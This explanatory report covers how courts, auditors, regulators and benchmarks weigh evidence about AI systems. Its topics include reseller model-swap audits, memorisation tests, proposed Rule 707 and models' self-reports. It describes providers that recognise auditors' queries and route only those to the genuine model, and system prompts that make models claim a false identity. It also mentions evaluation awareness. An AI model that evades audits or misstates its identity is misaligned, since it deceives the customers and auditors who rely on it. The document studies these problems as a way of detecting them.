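# What Counts as Evidence About an AI System in Courts, Audits, Regulatory Filings, Benchmarks and Forecasting

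## What does it mean to admit evidence about an AI system?

Evidence about an AI system is any material a decision-maker uses to settle a question of fact about it: what the system can do, how it tends to behave, who can change it, or which system it is. One such question is whether a paid service runs the model its seller advertised. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses where customers reach a particular model) at three unofficial resellers of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity.

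How much that result counts depends on who is deciding. A customer who sued a reseller in an American court would normally have to persuade a judge or jury that a swap was more likely than not, using only evidence that the court's rules admit. An auditor would want to examine server logs and the reseller's bills from the official provider, and compare them with criteria set in advance. A forecasting platform, which takes predictions on dated questions and later scores them or pays them out, would consult the resolution source, which is the page or body that the question names to decide its answer. Its staff might never look at the identity tests. A forum is any body that decides claims under stated rules, so regulators and benchmark operators are forums too.

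### Technical terms

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph of text, using numbers called weights that its developer set through training. Model identity means which set of weights is producing the outputs. Most customers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a provider's computers and receive replies. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator of a service puts before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it learns to imitate the other. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

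An operator can rewrite the system prompt, fine-tune the weights or swap the whole model, and the customer's software will keep working as before. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a customer who uses a model through an API has no direct access to the weights or to the machines that run them. In most disputes about AI systems, one side similarly holds nearly all the facts and the other has to infer them from outputs.

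### Four legal terms

Suppose the customer sues and offers an identity test as evidence. Admissibility is whether the decision-maker may consider the test at all. In a US federal court, the judge decides this under Rule 104, which Crushendo's *FRE 104 Preliminary Questions* reproduces. The bar for relevance is low, since the test need only have "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable", according to Indiana University's copy of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Weight is how much the test, once admitted, should influence whoever finds the facts. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. Under *California Civil Jury Instruction CACI 200*, a jury that cannot decide whether the claim is more likely true than not must find that the party with the burden did not prove it. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before finding a fact.

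People often confuse whether evidence can be considered at all with how much weight it deserves. The U.S. Supreme Court separated the two questions in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019). Michael Biestek had applied for disability benefits, and an expert testified that the national economy had 240,000 bench-assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs of a kind he could still do. She relied partly on her own private surveys and declined to hand them over. Biestek argued that such testimony could never be enough to support a finding. The Court disagreed, but added that an expert's refusal to share data may count against her, and can be decisive when her evidence already looks doubtful. A developer that cites internal tests but withholds the transcripts is in much the same position. Its claim may be considered but given less weight, and how much less depends on what else is on the record.

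The *Biestek* hearing took place before an agency official, and such officials may take evidence that "would not be admissible in court". Only courts have rules of admissibility in the strict sense, but the other forums have looser counterparts. Regulators specify documents that a company must file. Auditors ask whether they have enough suitable evidence to support an opinion at the assurance level (the degree of confidence the opinion is meant to give) agreed at the outset. Benchmark operators accept scores produced by a set procedure, and forecasting platforms name acceptable sources. Regulators and auditors can usually look at anything, so for them most of the argument is about how much weight the evidence deserves and whether there is enough of it.

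### How sure the decision-maker must be

Substantial evidence is the least demanding of the four common standards in American law. The U.S. Supreme Court describes it as "more than a mere scintilla", meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion. Courts use it mainly to review agency findings. The judge asks whether the agency's record contains enough evidence to support the finding, and may uphold a finding that the judge would not have made. If an agency finds that a model has a dangerous capability and the developer challenges that finding in court, the agency will often have to meet this standard.

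Preponderance of the evidence is the ordinary civil standard. *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defines it as "more probably true than not true". Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* defines as evidence that leaves a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, must leave jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt but need not remove all possible doubt, according to the Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt*.

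The standard of proof depends little on how hard the facts are to obtain. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives claimed overtime pay from a food distributor, which had to prove that an exemption covered them. The workers argued that the distributor should have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, partly because employers control much of the relevant evidence. The justices unanimously disagreed. Preponderance of the evidence is the default because it splits the risk of error roughly equally between the parties. Courts depart from it when a statute or the Constitution requires, or in rare cases of unusual government coercion, such as taking away a person's citizenship. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would not face a heavier standard in an ordinary civil suit merely because it holds all the weights, logs and test results.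 But the overtime law did put the burden of proof on the employer, and a legislature could likewise require AI developers to prove facts about their models without changing the standard.

### Four kinds of property

A customer who asks "Is this the model I paid for?" is asking about identity, but customers often care more about something else, such as whether the service gives sound medical answers. Claims about AI systems concern four kinds of property, and the audit by Zhang and colleagues happened to touch on all four.

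Capability is what a system can do. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through all the resellers examined. Any such score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computation and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers used poor elicitation methods.

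A behavioural tendency is what a system usually does when it could do several things. The auditors measured the harmfulness of replies to requests that a model should refuse, and the resellers' scores ranged from about 0.23 points below the official baseline to nearly twice its value. Tendencies are described by how often a behaviour occurs and in what circumstances. Testing them is also complicated by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which has no parallel in testing a bridge or a drug.

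Control concerns who can alter or stop the system. Fifteen of the 17 reseller services in the wider survey belonged to individuals who gave no transparent or verifiable identity, and none of the services publicly documented where it sent its customers' requests. Test questions can't provide this missing information, and an endpoint that passes every check on Monday may have another model behind it on Tuesday. Evidence about control comes mostly from documents such as contracts, access permissions and change logs.

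Identity is which set of weights is producing the outputs, and provenance is how the model came to be, including whether someone built it from another model's weights or outputs. A cheap substitute distilled from the advertised model has the wrong identity, but its provenance leads back to that model, which is one reason it might pass for it. Identity can also be unclear, because honest providers do not all run a model in the same way, and some compress the weights to save memory. The parties need to settle whether a compressed copy still counts as "the model" before anyone tests for it.

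Evidence for one kind of property is often weak evidence for another. The collapse in MedQA scores is strong evidence that the resellers' customers were getting worse answers. It is much weaker evidence of a model swap, because a faulty configuration could also lower scores. Zhang and colleagues referred to substitution only where an endpoint's outputs matched a specific other model. Even then, they wrote that a match "supports but does not prove" identity, and they did not take it to establish that the operator meant to deceive. Findings about one system also transfer poorly to others. Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter of the scientific manual for American judges, advises that courts will have to examine each AI system on its own facts instead of relying on precedent alone.

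### Three sources of evidence

Evidence about these properties comes mainly from the model, from its developer or from an outsider. A self-report is what a model says about its own identity, abilities or behaviour. It costs one question to obtain. A developer statement is what the company that made the model says about it, whether in an advertisement, in a sworn declaration or in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, limits and risks. Developers know more than anyone else about their models and have the most to gain from a flattering account. (A reseller's advertisement is neither of these. It is the claim in dispute.)

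An independent test is a measurement that someone other than the developer designs and runs. Grimm, Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence*, say a court should look for two qualities in an AI application: validity, or whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliability, or whether it gives consistent results in similar circumstances. A test of a model needs both, and independence doesn't guarantee either. An independent tester also relies on access that the party being tested controls. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise an auditor's unusual queries and send only those to the genuine model. Zhang's team did not contact the resellers during its audit, because doing so could have changed what the endpoints served.

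### How far a piece of evidence should move anyone

The strength of evidence has a standard measure, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, combines that ratio with what the decision-maker believed beforehand:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a shopkeeper knows that one banknote in a hundred is counterfeit, so the prior odds that a given note is fake are 1 to 99. A detector pen marks 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine notes, which gives a mark a likelihood ratio of 90/5 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds by 18 gives posterior odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%, so a marked note is still probably genuine. If a second detector with the same error rates but a different method also marks the note, the odds rise to 324 to 99, or about 77%. Multiplying by 18 again is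 valid only if the two detectors err independently, so using the same pen twice would add almost no evidence.

The legal terms fit this scheme fairly well. Relevant evidence has a likelihood ratio other than 1, and its weight is how far the ratio is from 1. The standard of proof is the posterior odds that the decision-maker requires (for preponderance, anything better than even), and the burden of proof determines which side loses when the odds fall short. The fit is imperfect because the jury instructions put no number on the two higher standards, and because courts exclude some highly informative evidence, such as privileged conversations, for reasons unrelated to its strength.

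Prior odds matter as much for models as for banknotes. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for detecting providers that answer only a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. The test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest endpoints, and in 13 of 16 trial settings it detected the substitution of 10% of requests at least 69% of the time. An alarm in those 13 settings therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 10. If a provider has a good reputation and the prior odds of cheating are, say, 1 to 20, a ratio of 10 raises the probability of cheating to only one in three, so a claim based on the alarm alone would fail on the preponderance standard. The same alarm raises the probability to about 91% for a reseller already suspected at even odds.

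A model's self-report is weak evidence of its identity. An operator who has swapped the model can write a system prompt telling the substitute to give the advertised name, so that name is nearly as probable from a substitute as from the real model, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A self-report may also add little to a developer's statement. If the developer trained the model to describe itself in a certain way, both come from the same source.

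Forums seldom do this calculation. Instead, each accepts a certain kind of evidence by default until someone objects, and has some penalty, light or heavy, for being caught in a falsehood. The usual defaults and penalties are as follows.

| Forum | Who decides | Who must prove | What it accepts by default | What a false statement costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | The judge on admissibility; a jury, or the judge alone, on the facts | Usually the party making the claim, unless a statute puts the burden elsewhere | Relevant evidence that no other rule excludes | The case, sanctions, and prosecution for perjury if the speaker was under oath |
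| Regulator | Agency officials, subject to review by courts | The developer, for whatever the law tells it to show; the agency, for a violation | The documents that the developer has to file | Fines or corrective orders; prosecution for deliberate lies to officials |
| Auditor | The auditor, against criteria set in advance | The company under audit supplies the records; the auditor must gather enough to support an opinion | Records, interviews and tests that bear on the criteria | An unfavourable or withdrawn opinion, and sometimes liability to people who relied on it |
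| Benchmark operator | The people who run the leaderboard | Whoever submits the score, unless the operator runs the test | A score from the benchmark's own procedure | Removal of the score, and embarrassment |
| Forecasting platform | The platform's staff, or a body that they appoint | No party; the wording of the question sets the test | Whatever the named resolution source publishes | Often nothing for the speaker; forecasters on the wrong side lose points or money |

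## What do courts require before they hear evidence about a model?

In a US federal court, relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule excludes it, and several rules can exclude a test of a language model. An invented case shows how they work. A novelist sues a developer, claiming that its model has memorised her book, meaning it can reproduce long stretches word for word. Her expert picks 200 passages, prompts the model with the first 50 words of each in ten separate runs, and records the output. In 60 of the 2,000 runs, spread over 24 passages, the model produces the next 50 words exactly. The novelist offers these results as an exhibit.

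The judge decides whether the jury sees evidence about a model. On most preliminary questions, the party offering the evidence has to persuade the judge by a preponderance of the evidence. This standard comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) and doesn't appear in the text of Rule 104(a). According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the omission led many courts to treat the requirements for expert testimony as matters of weight, which the jury assesses after the evidence is admitted. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules. In May 2026 it voted unanimously to seek public comment on writing the standard into the rule. The same confusion can affect model tests, because a judge can easily admit the results and treat objections about too few runs or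 a missing control group as matters of weight.

### Relevance (Rules 401 and 403)

Verbatim text from a novel makes it more probable that the model memorised the novel, so the exhibit easily meets Rule 401. It is less clear what else the exhibit makes more probable. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for extracting training data from models, has written advice for a hypothetical lawyer who wants to cite his papers. His team prompts models adversarially, so its results describe the worst case rather than the average one. The results are also lower bounds on how much a model has memorised, and they come from searches for personal information, not expressive works. If the novelist's expert worked in the same way, the expert's results would be good evidence that a determined person can extract her text, but poor evidence that ordinary users do. They also would not show that the other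 176 passages are absent from the model.

The test must also be relevant to the model in dispute. Developers retire versions, and by the time of a trial the version the novelist complains about may exist only on the company's servers. A test of its successor is relevant if evidence connects the two, such as company records showing that both were trained on the same books. Without such evidence, the developer can fairly object that the expert tested a different product. Her lawyers would be wise to ask the court early to order the developer to preserve the old weights and give the expert access to them.

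Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. A poster that shows the six most striking continuations but doesn't mention the 1,940 runs that failed gives the opposing party grounds to object under this rule. Presenting the full table of results mostly removes those grounds.

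### Authentication (Rule 901)

The novelist must also produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the exhibit is what she says it is, a record of what this developer's model produced on certain dates. This is not hard, because the expert can testify that he ran the test, and request logs and billing records can back him up. Rule 901(b)(9) also lets her authenticate the product of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it gives an accurate result. Here the process is the script that sent the prompts and compared the replies with the book, and the expert can check it on texts where he already knows the answer.

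The script can't establish which weights the endpoint used, though. A log records the model name that the service reported, and Zhang and colleagues' audit of resellers shows that this name can be unreliable. Buying access directly from the developer removes the risk that a reseller has swapped the model. Even then, the developer may have updated the model or its system prompt between the first run and the last, so the expert should use a fixed version name if the service offers one, and keep dated logs.

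A party can also authenticate machine-generated records with a certificate under Rule 902(13) instead of a live witness. The certificate establishes only where the records came from, so the opponent may still argue that they are unreliable.

Chat transcripts are easy to fake. Furman's committee has been working on a Rule 901(c) for items, including text, that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. A party alleging fabrication would have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than authentication normally requires. The draft would not cover a false transcript that someone typed out, because no generative AI was involved. The committee has held the draft back, partly because the problem still looks rare in federal courts. Of 931 judges who answered a survey,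 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge.

### Hearsay (Rule 801)

Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the current trial or hearing, offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A model is not a person, and the novelist offers the continuations to show that the model produced them, not that what they assert is true. Furman's committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

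Human statements about a test can be hearsay. The expert's written report is hearsay if the expert doesn't testify. Whether a system card is hearsay depends on who offers it. If the novelist uses it against the developer, it is an opposing party's statement, which Rule 801(d)(2) excludes from hearsay. If the developer offers its own card to prove that its safeguards work, the developer needs a hearsay exception or a witness who can answer questions. Rule 703 lets an expert rely on such a document if others in the field reasonably would, but strictly limits how much of it the jury may hear.

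The Constitution adds a limit in criminal trials. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert may not relay an absent analyst's testimonial findings to the jury. Lower courts have split over whether the expert may rely on those findings without relaying them, and most appear to have decided that the expert may not. A prosecutor who wants to use a laboratory's evaluation of a model would be wise to call the person who ran the evaluation as a witness.

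### Reliability (Rule 702 and *Daubert*)

The hardest test for the exhibit is Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. The novelist must show that the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed some factors for judges to consider when assessing a method: whether it can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance in the field. A method need not satisfy every factor. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2023) reduced the inquiry to a qualified expert, a reliable methodology and a reasonable fit with the case. He was ruling in a copyright suit by Thomson Reuters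 against Ross, the maker of an AI legal-research tool.

Many tests of models are weak on error rate. A memorisation test, for example, can give a false positive when a passage consists of stock phrases or quotes something famous. Experts usually address this with a control, running the same test on comparable books that the model cannot have seen, such as novels written after its training ended, and counting the matches. One match in 2,000 control runs, against 60 for the novelist's book, would make coincidence a poor explanation. Without a control, the expert has no false-positive rate to report when the developer's lawyers ask for one.

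Repeatability is awkward for a different reason. Language models usually pick each token (a word or fragment of a word) at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can produce different text. The probability of producing an exact passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 99%, the whole passage appears in about 61% of runs. At 90% per token, it appears in about 0.5% of runs, and an expert who tries ten times has a 95% chance of never seeing it. A defence expert who repeats the test and finds nothing may therefore not have contradicted the original result. Both sides should compare how often the passage appears, using enough runs and the same settings.

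An expert can calculate those probabilities directly for a model whose weights are public. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Lemley, Cooper and colleagues used a probabilistic technique to extract text from 13 such models. The text came from Books3, a large collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. They extracted substantial parts of at least some books from different models, and they argue that both sides in copyright suits oversimplify what models have memorised.

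Parties have to sample a closed model through its developer, and they may fight over how much data is enough. Music publishers suing Anthropic wanted 24.4 million prompts and outputs from its model Claude, which their expert said would give a 5% relative margin of error. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* reports that Anthropic wanted to hand over 1 million, even at a margin of 25%. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so cutting the margin to one-fifth requires about 25 times the data.

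No number of runs can show everything that was in a model's secret training data. The novelist's expert may not know whether her book was in the training set or whether the model picked up her sentences from reviews and fan sites. The remedy is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other. In a suit by authors against the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML, a magistrate judge let the plaintiffs question five witnesses beyond the usual ten, according to the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

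### Experts who test a model with a model

The same case, *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* in San Francisco, includes a dispute about what counts as a reliable method. The authors' expert used a language model to help decide whether another model had memorised their works and styles. In this technique, called LLM-as-judge, a tester gives a model the text and instructions for scoring it, then records the result.

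The companies want the court to exclude the authors' expert. They argue that language models have limitations and that prompting ChatGPT and repeating its answers about memorisation doesn't make someone an expert (*Mosaic Copyright Defendants*, Mealey's, 2026). The authors reply that he knows how language models are trained and used, that he easily passes a low bar for admissibility, and that using a model for testing is no reason to exclude his opinion (*Authors*, Mealey's, 2026).

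The companies object to both the expert and his method. Expertise in how models work may answer the first objection, but it doesn't show that the judging model gives right answers. An expert can test this by having people score a sample of the same passages without seeing the model's answers, then reporting how often the people and the model agree. He can also add passages that the tested model could not have memorised. Ordinary software can find verbatim copying without a judging model, so the method seems most useful for assessing similarity of style, where its answers are hardest to check because such similarity is a matter of opinion (and copyright does not protect style as such).

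An opponent who wants to check an LLM judge will also want its prompts, since slight changes in wording can change a score. Courts have not settled whether experts must hand them over. In May 2026 a federal court in another case ordered a plaintiff to produce the prompts its expert had used to analyse documents. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that the plaintiff objected and the court then stayed the order. The plaintiff says the prompts do not exist. According to Mayer Brown (2026), it also argues that the magistrate judge applied the broad rule on relevant material instead of the narrower one on expert disclosure, and that an agreement between the parties protects such iterative research materials.

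Even a sound memorisation test would cover only part of the Mosaic case. One claim is that Databricks copied the authors' books while developing its DBRX models. The companies say the complaint describes copying in early development, not in training. Judge Charles Breyer initially dismissed that claim but let an amended version proceed in April (*Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, 2026). If the companies are right about the facts, the released model might show no trace of the books, and the proof would have to come from files and witnesses.

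The court has yet to rule on the expert. PayAuthors reports in *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) that a clerk's notice of 15 October moved the hearing from 30 October to 18 December 2026, when it will be held by video only. The hearing covers the motions to exclude experts and both sides' requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

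### Proposed Rule 707

The Mosaic expert has to satisfy Rule 702 because he is a witness offering an opinion. It is unclear what standard would apply if the authors had filed the judging model's verdicts without an expert. Furman gives the example of facial recognition results from a witness who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. A certificate under Rule 902(13) might get such results admitted without a witness. Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap.

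The version released for public comment in August 2025 applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and others found the exception for "simple scientific instruments" too vague. Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to go without experts, because it described how to get AI output admitted without one.

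Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department told the committee that it would rather have no Rule 707 and that judges can already demand an expert when they need one. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, answered that defenders are seeing such evidence now. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, from the output of an AI tool that searches the contents for patterns and infers who knows whom. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that a judge today could admit that kind of analysis through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny. Roth and Owens have the stronger argument, because the power to demand an expert only helps when judges use it.

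The committee's redraft covers "artificial intelligence" rather than all machine-generated output. Whoever offers the output must establish that it will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. They must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" a court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. They must also give the other side reasonable notice. Facts that a court can take as given, such as distances on Google Maps, are exempt.

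On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish this version for comment, and its report to the parent committee's 3–4 June meeting recommended no action for the time being. Instead, it planned a mini-conference for its autumn meeting, with one panel of AI experts and another of civil and criminal litigators. According to the minutes, a rule published in summer 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, a rule published in summer 2027 would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

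Rule 707 concerns AI output that a party offers as evidence of something else, such as whose face is in a photograph. It would not apply to the novelist's exhibit, because she has an expert and because the model's output is what she is trying to prove. It could still have a large indirect effect on evidence about AI, because anyone offering AI output would have to prove that the system works and would need studies to do so. The draft note to the rule suggests that judges look for validation in circumstances similar to the case, records that allow someone to reproduce or audit the output, evaluation by bodies independent of the developer, and access for the opponent. Few developers' own documents would meet all of these criteria. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises courts to find in most cases that its reliability has not been shown, unless an expert can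 describe its training and point to a low error rate.

### Two rulings on whether a model contains copies

A court that admits a memorisation test as evidence must still decide what the test proves. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model contained copies of protected works. They reached opposite results, on very different evidence.

In Munich, the German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics, and ChatGPT produced recognisable versions of them in response to simple requests. The regional court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It inferred that the model's parameters held the lyrics in a reproducible form, and ruled that this was copying in the legal sense. The court rejected OpenAI's arguments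 that its models store only what they have learned from all their training text, not any particular text, and that users are responsible for the output their prompts produce. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

A model that had not memorised a song would hardly ever produce its lyrics on request, so producing them is very strong evidence of memorisation. Anyone repeating the test would have to turn off web search, because lyrics a chatbot looks up are not evidence of what its weights contain. The legal inference from "can reproduce" to "contains a copy" is more open to argument.

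In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any of the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country, because making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty did not contend that the weights stored its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy, and Stable Diffusion never had. Getty won in part on trade marks, since some images from early versions carried its watermarks. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

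Nobody at the London trial tried to prove that the image model had memorised anything, so it would be a mistake to cite the judgment as a finding, based on testing, that image models memorise nothing. The novelist's 60 exact continuations are the kind of evidence that GEMA had and Getty did not offer.

### The English presumption about computers

English courts also presume that a computer, like any other machine, was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. From 1984, a statute required prosecutors to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical, and the common-law presumption has applied since. A defendant now has to raise some evidence of a fault before the prosecution must prove that the system was reliable.

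The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, which Fujitsu built, reported shortfalls at local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of the people who ran them of theft, false accounting and similar offences. The defendants could not point to faults in the system because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause apparent shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

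From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. Even apart from Horizon, the presumption is a poor fit for language models. Unlike a till, which adds up wrongly only when it is faulty, a language model can invent a fact while running exactly as its developers built it. Showing that it was "working correctly" therefore does little to establish that its answer was true. The American draft of Rule 707 puts the burden of proof on the party offering the output, who is more likely to be able to get information about the system.

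### Error rates that nobody has measured

A rule that requires an error rate is of limited use if nobody has measured one. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examined the rules, policies, ethics opinions and training materials on AI that apply to lawyers, judges and court staff in New York State. They mostly concern AI tools for legal work, not exhibits at trial, but they call for the same kind of evidence. According to training materials, lawyers should ask whether a tool has a known error rate. Experts from the National Center for State Courts recommended "independent testing and evaluation" to New York's bar association, which has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

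Williams cites research in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of case-law questions incorrectly, and another study in which commercial legal-research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. These figures describe particular tools at one point in time, and the methods differ too much for a fair comparison. They also don't measure how serious the errors were or how likely a reader was to catch them. A lawyer therefore has some evidence about error rates, but not enough to decide how carefully to check a particular brief.

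Williams argues that the institutions prescribe procedure in place of evidence. A model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026 requires anyone who uses AI for a court filing to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to review the result carefully. Careful review can catch an invented case, but it is much less likely to catch a relevant precedent that the tool left out, because nothing on the page points to the omission and finding it means doing the research again. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output.

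Williams works for the New York courts, and his study covers only one state, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. The study also shows that legal aid organisations, which have little money and few technical staff, are advised to work out error rates themselves. Judges are in a similar position, and at least one has improvised reliability experiments on a chatbot while deciding a case.

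## Is a model's statement about itself evidence?

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), Judge Jonathan Schopf of Saratoga County, New York, experimented with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, and also questioned it about itself. He had to decide whether a trustee should have sold a property in the Bahamas years earlier than she did. The beneficiary's damages expert, Charles Ranson, had cross-checked his figures with Copilot but could not recall what he had typed or explain how Copilot arrived at its output.

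Schopf asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 put into a Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He then asked Copilot whether it was accurate, whether it was reliable, and whether its calculations were "reliable enough for use in court". Its answer about reliability began "You bet". Its answer about court use was that Copilot could give accurate information, but "it should always be verified by experts".

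The three figures are better evidence of how well Copilot does arithmetic than its three answers about itself. The figures differ, so at most one can be exactly right, and anyone can check them against the fund's published returns. The answers change with the wording of the question, and a chatbot that habitually adds cautions would give them whether its arithmetic was good or bad. Schopf read the answers as a sign that Copilot's developers recognise the need for human supervision, but Microsoft's documentation would have been better evidence of that.

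The ABA Journal headlined its article *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, but the ruling did not rest on that exchange. Schopf found that the beneficiary had not proved any breach of duty, so the question of damages never arose. He had also rejected Ranson's figures for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. They ran from 2004, although the trust did not own the property until 2008, and the supplementary report left out the $485,000 that the property eventually sold for.

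Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing, where a New York judge asks whether the relevant field generally accepts a method. He noted that the record contained no evidence of Copilot's reliability. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, the internet-law scholar Eric Goldman saw no need for a special rule for AI. Experts already have to show their method, and Goldman thought this requirement covers a chatbot query just as it covers a spreadsheet. His approach would have caught the main fault in *Weber*, that nobody could repeat what Ranson had done.

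### Hearsay and reliability

A hearsay objection to Copilot's answers would probably have failed, since Copilot is not a person. An article on a Pace University law blog explains that courts already decline to treat breathalyser readings and GPS data as hearsay for this reason. Chatbots are a harder case because their output sounds like testimony. That output would also fit poorly into the exceptions to the hearsay rule. For example, one exception admits statements people make in shock, on the theory that they have had no time to invent anything, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot.

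A statement can fall outside the hearsay rule and still be unreliable. The rule guards against the faults of absent human witnesses, such as poor memory and insincerity, and does not test machines. A breathalyser reading carries weight because calibration records show how often the device is right. A model's self-report likewise needs to be backed by a measured rate of correct answers in conditions like those of the case.

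A model's statement about itself sometimes repeats what a person wrote. If an operator writes in the system prompt that the model is Claude, the model's answer "I am Claude" relays the operator's assertion. A lawyer could argue that the hearsay rule applies to the operator's sentence, even though it reached the customer through a machine.

### Where a model's name comes from

A language model answers "Which model are you?" as it answers any other question, by producing text that its training and prompt make likely. Training text from the web includes many conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants, and a model with no other guidance may identify itself as one of them. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model does not learn its own name unless its developer trains it to.

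Developers therefore train their models to give the right name. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, once sent a user who wanted API details to an OpenAI page, which led to speculation that it was ChatGPT under another brand. The company denied this and blamed overlapping training data. When Li and colleagues later tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same paragraph naming iFlytek. But iFlytek could have trained it to give that answer just as easily if the speculation had been true.

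The system prompt can override all of this. In July 2026, researchers gave seven models a series of identities, each assigned by adding one line to the system prompt. In 29 of 38 pairings of a model with a name other than its own, the model gave the assigned name at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted "you are Kimi" in all ten runs. The models also changed their stated training cutoff to suit the assigned name, so asking about the cutoff would not reliably reveal that the name was false.

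The weights produce the model's answer, but the model has no way to read them, and they are not labeled.

### How often models give the wrong name

Li and colleagues asked 27 models up to 77 questions each, stopping when a model showed confusion about its identity. Seven models (26%) did, most often by naming the wrong creator. The team attributed this to hallucination rather than copying because the confused models' outputs differed in statistics such as how often each part of speech appeared. This is a weak test for copying, because a model can pick up another model's name and habits from that model's outputs and still use a different mix of nouns and verbs.

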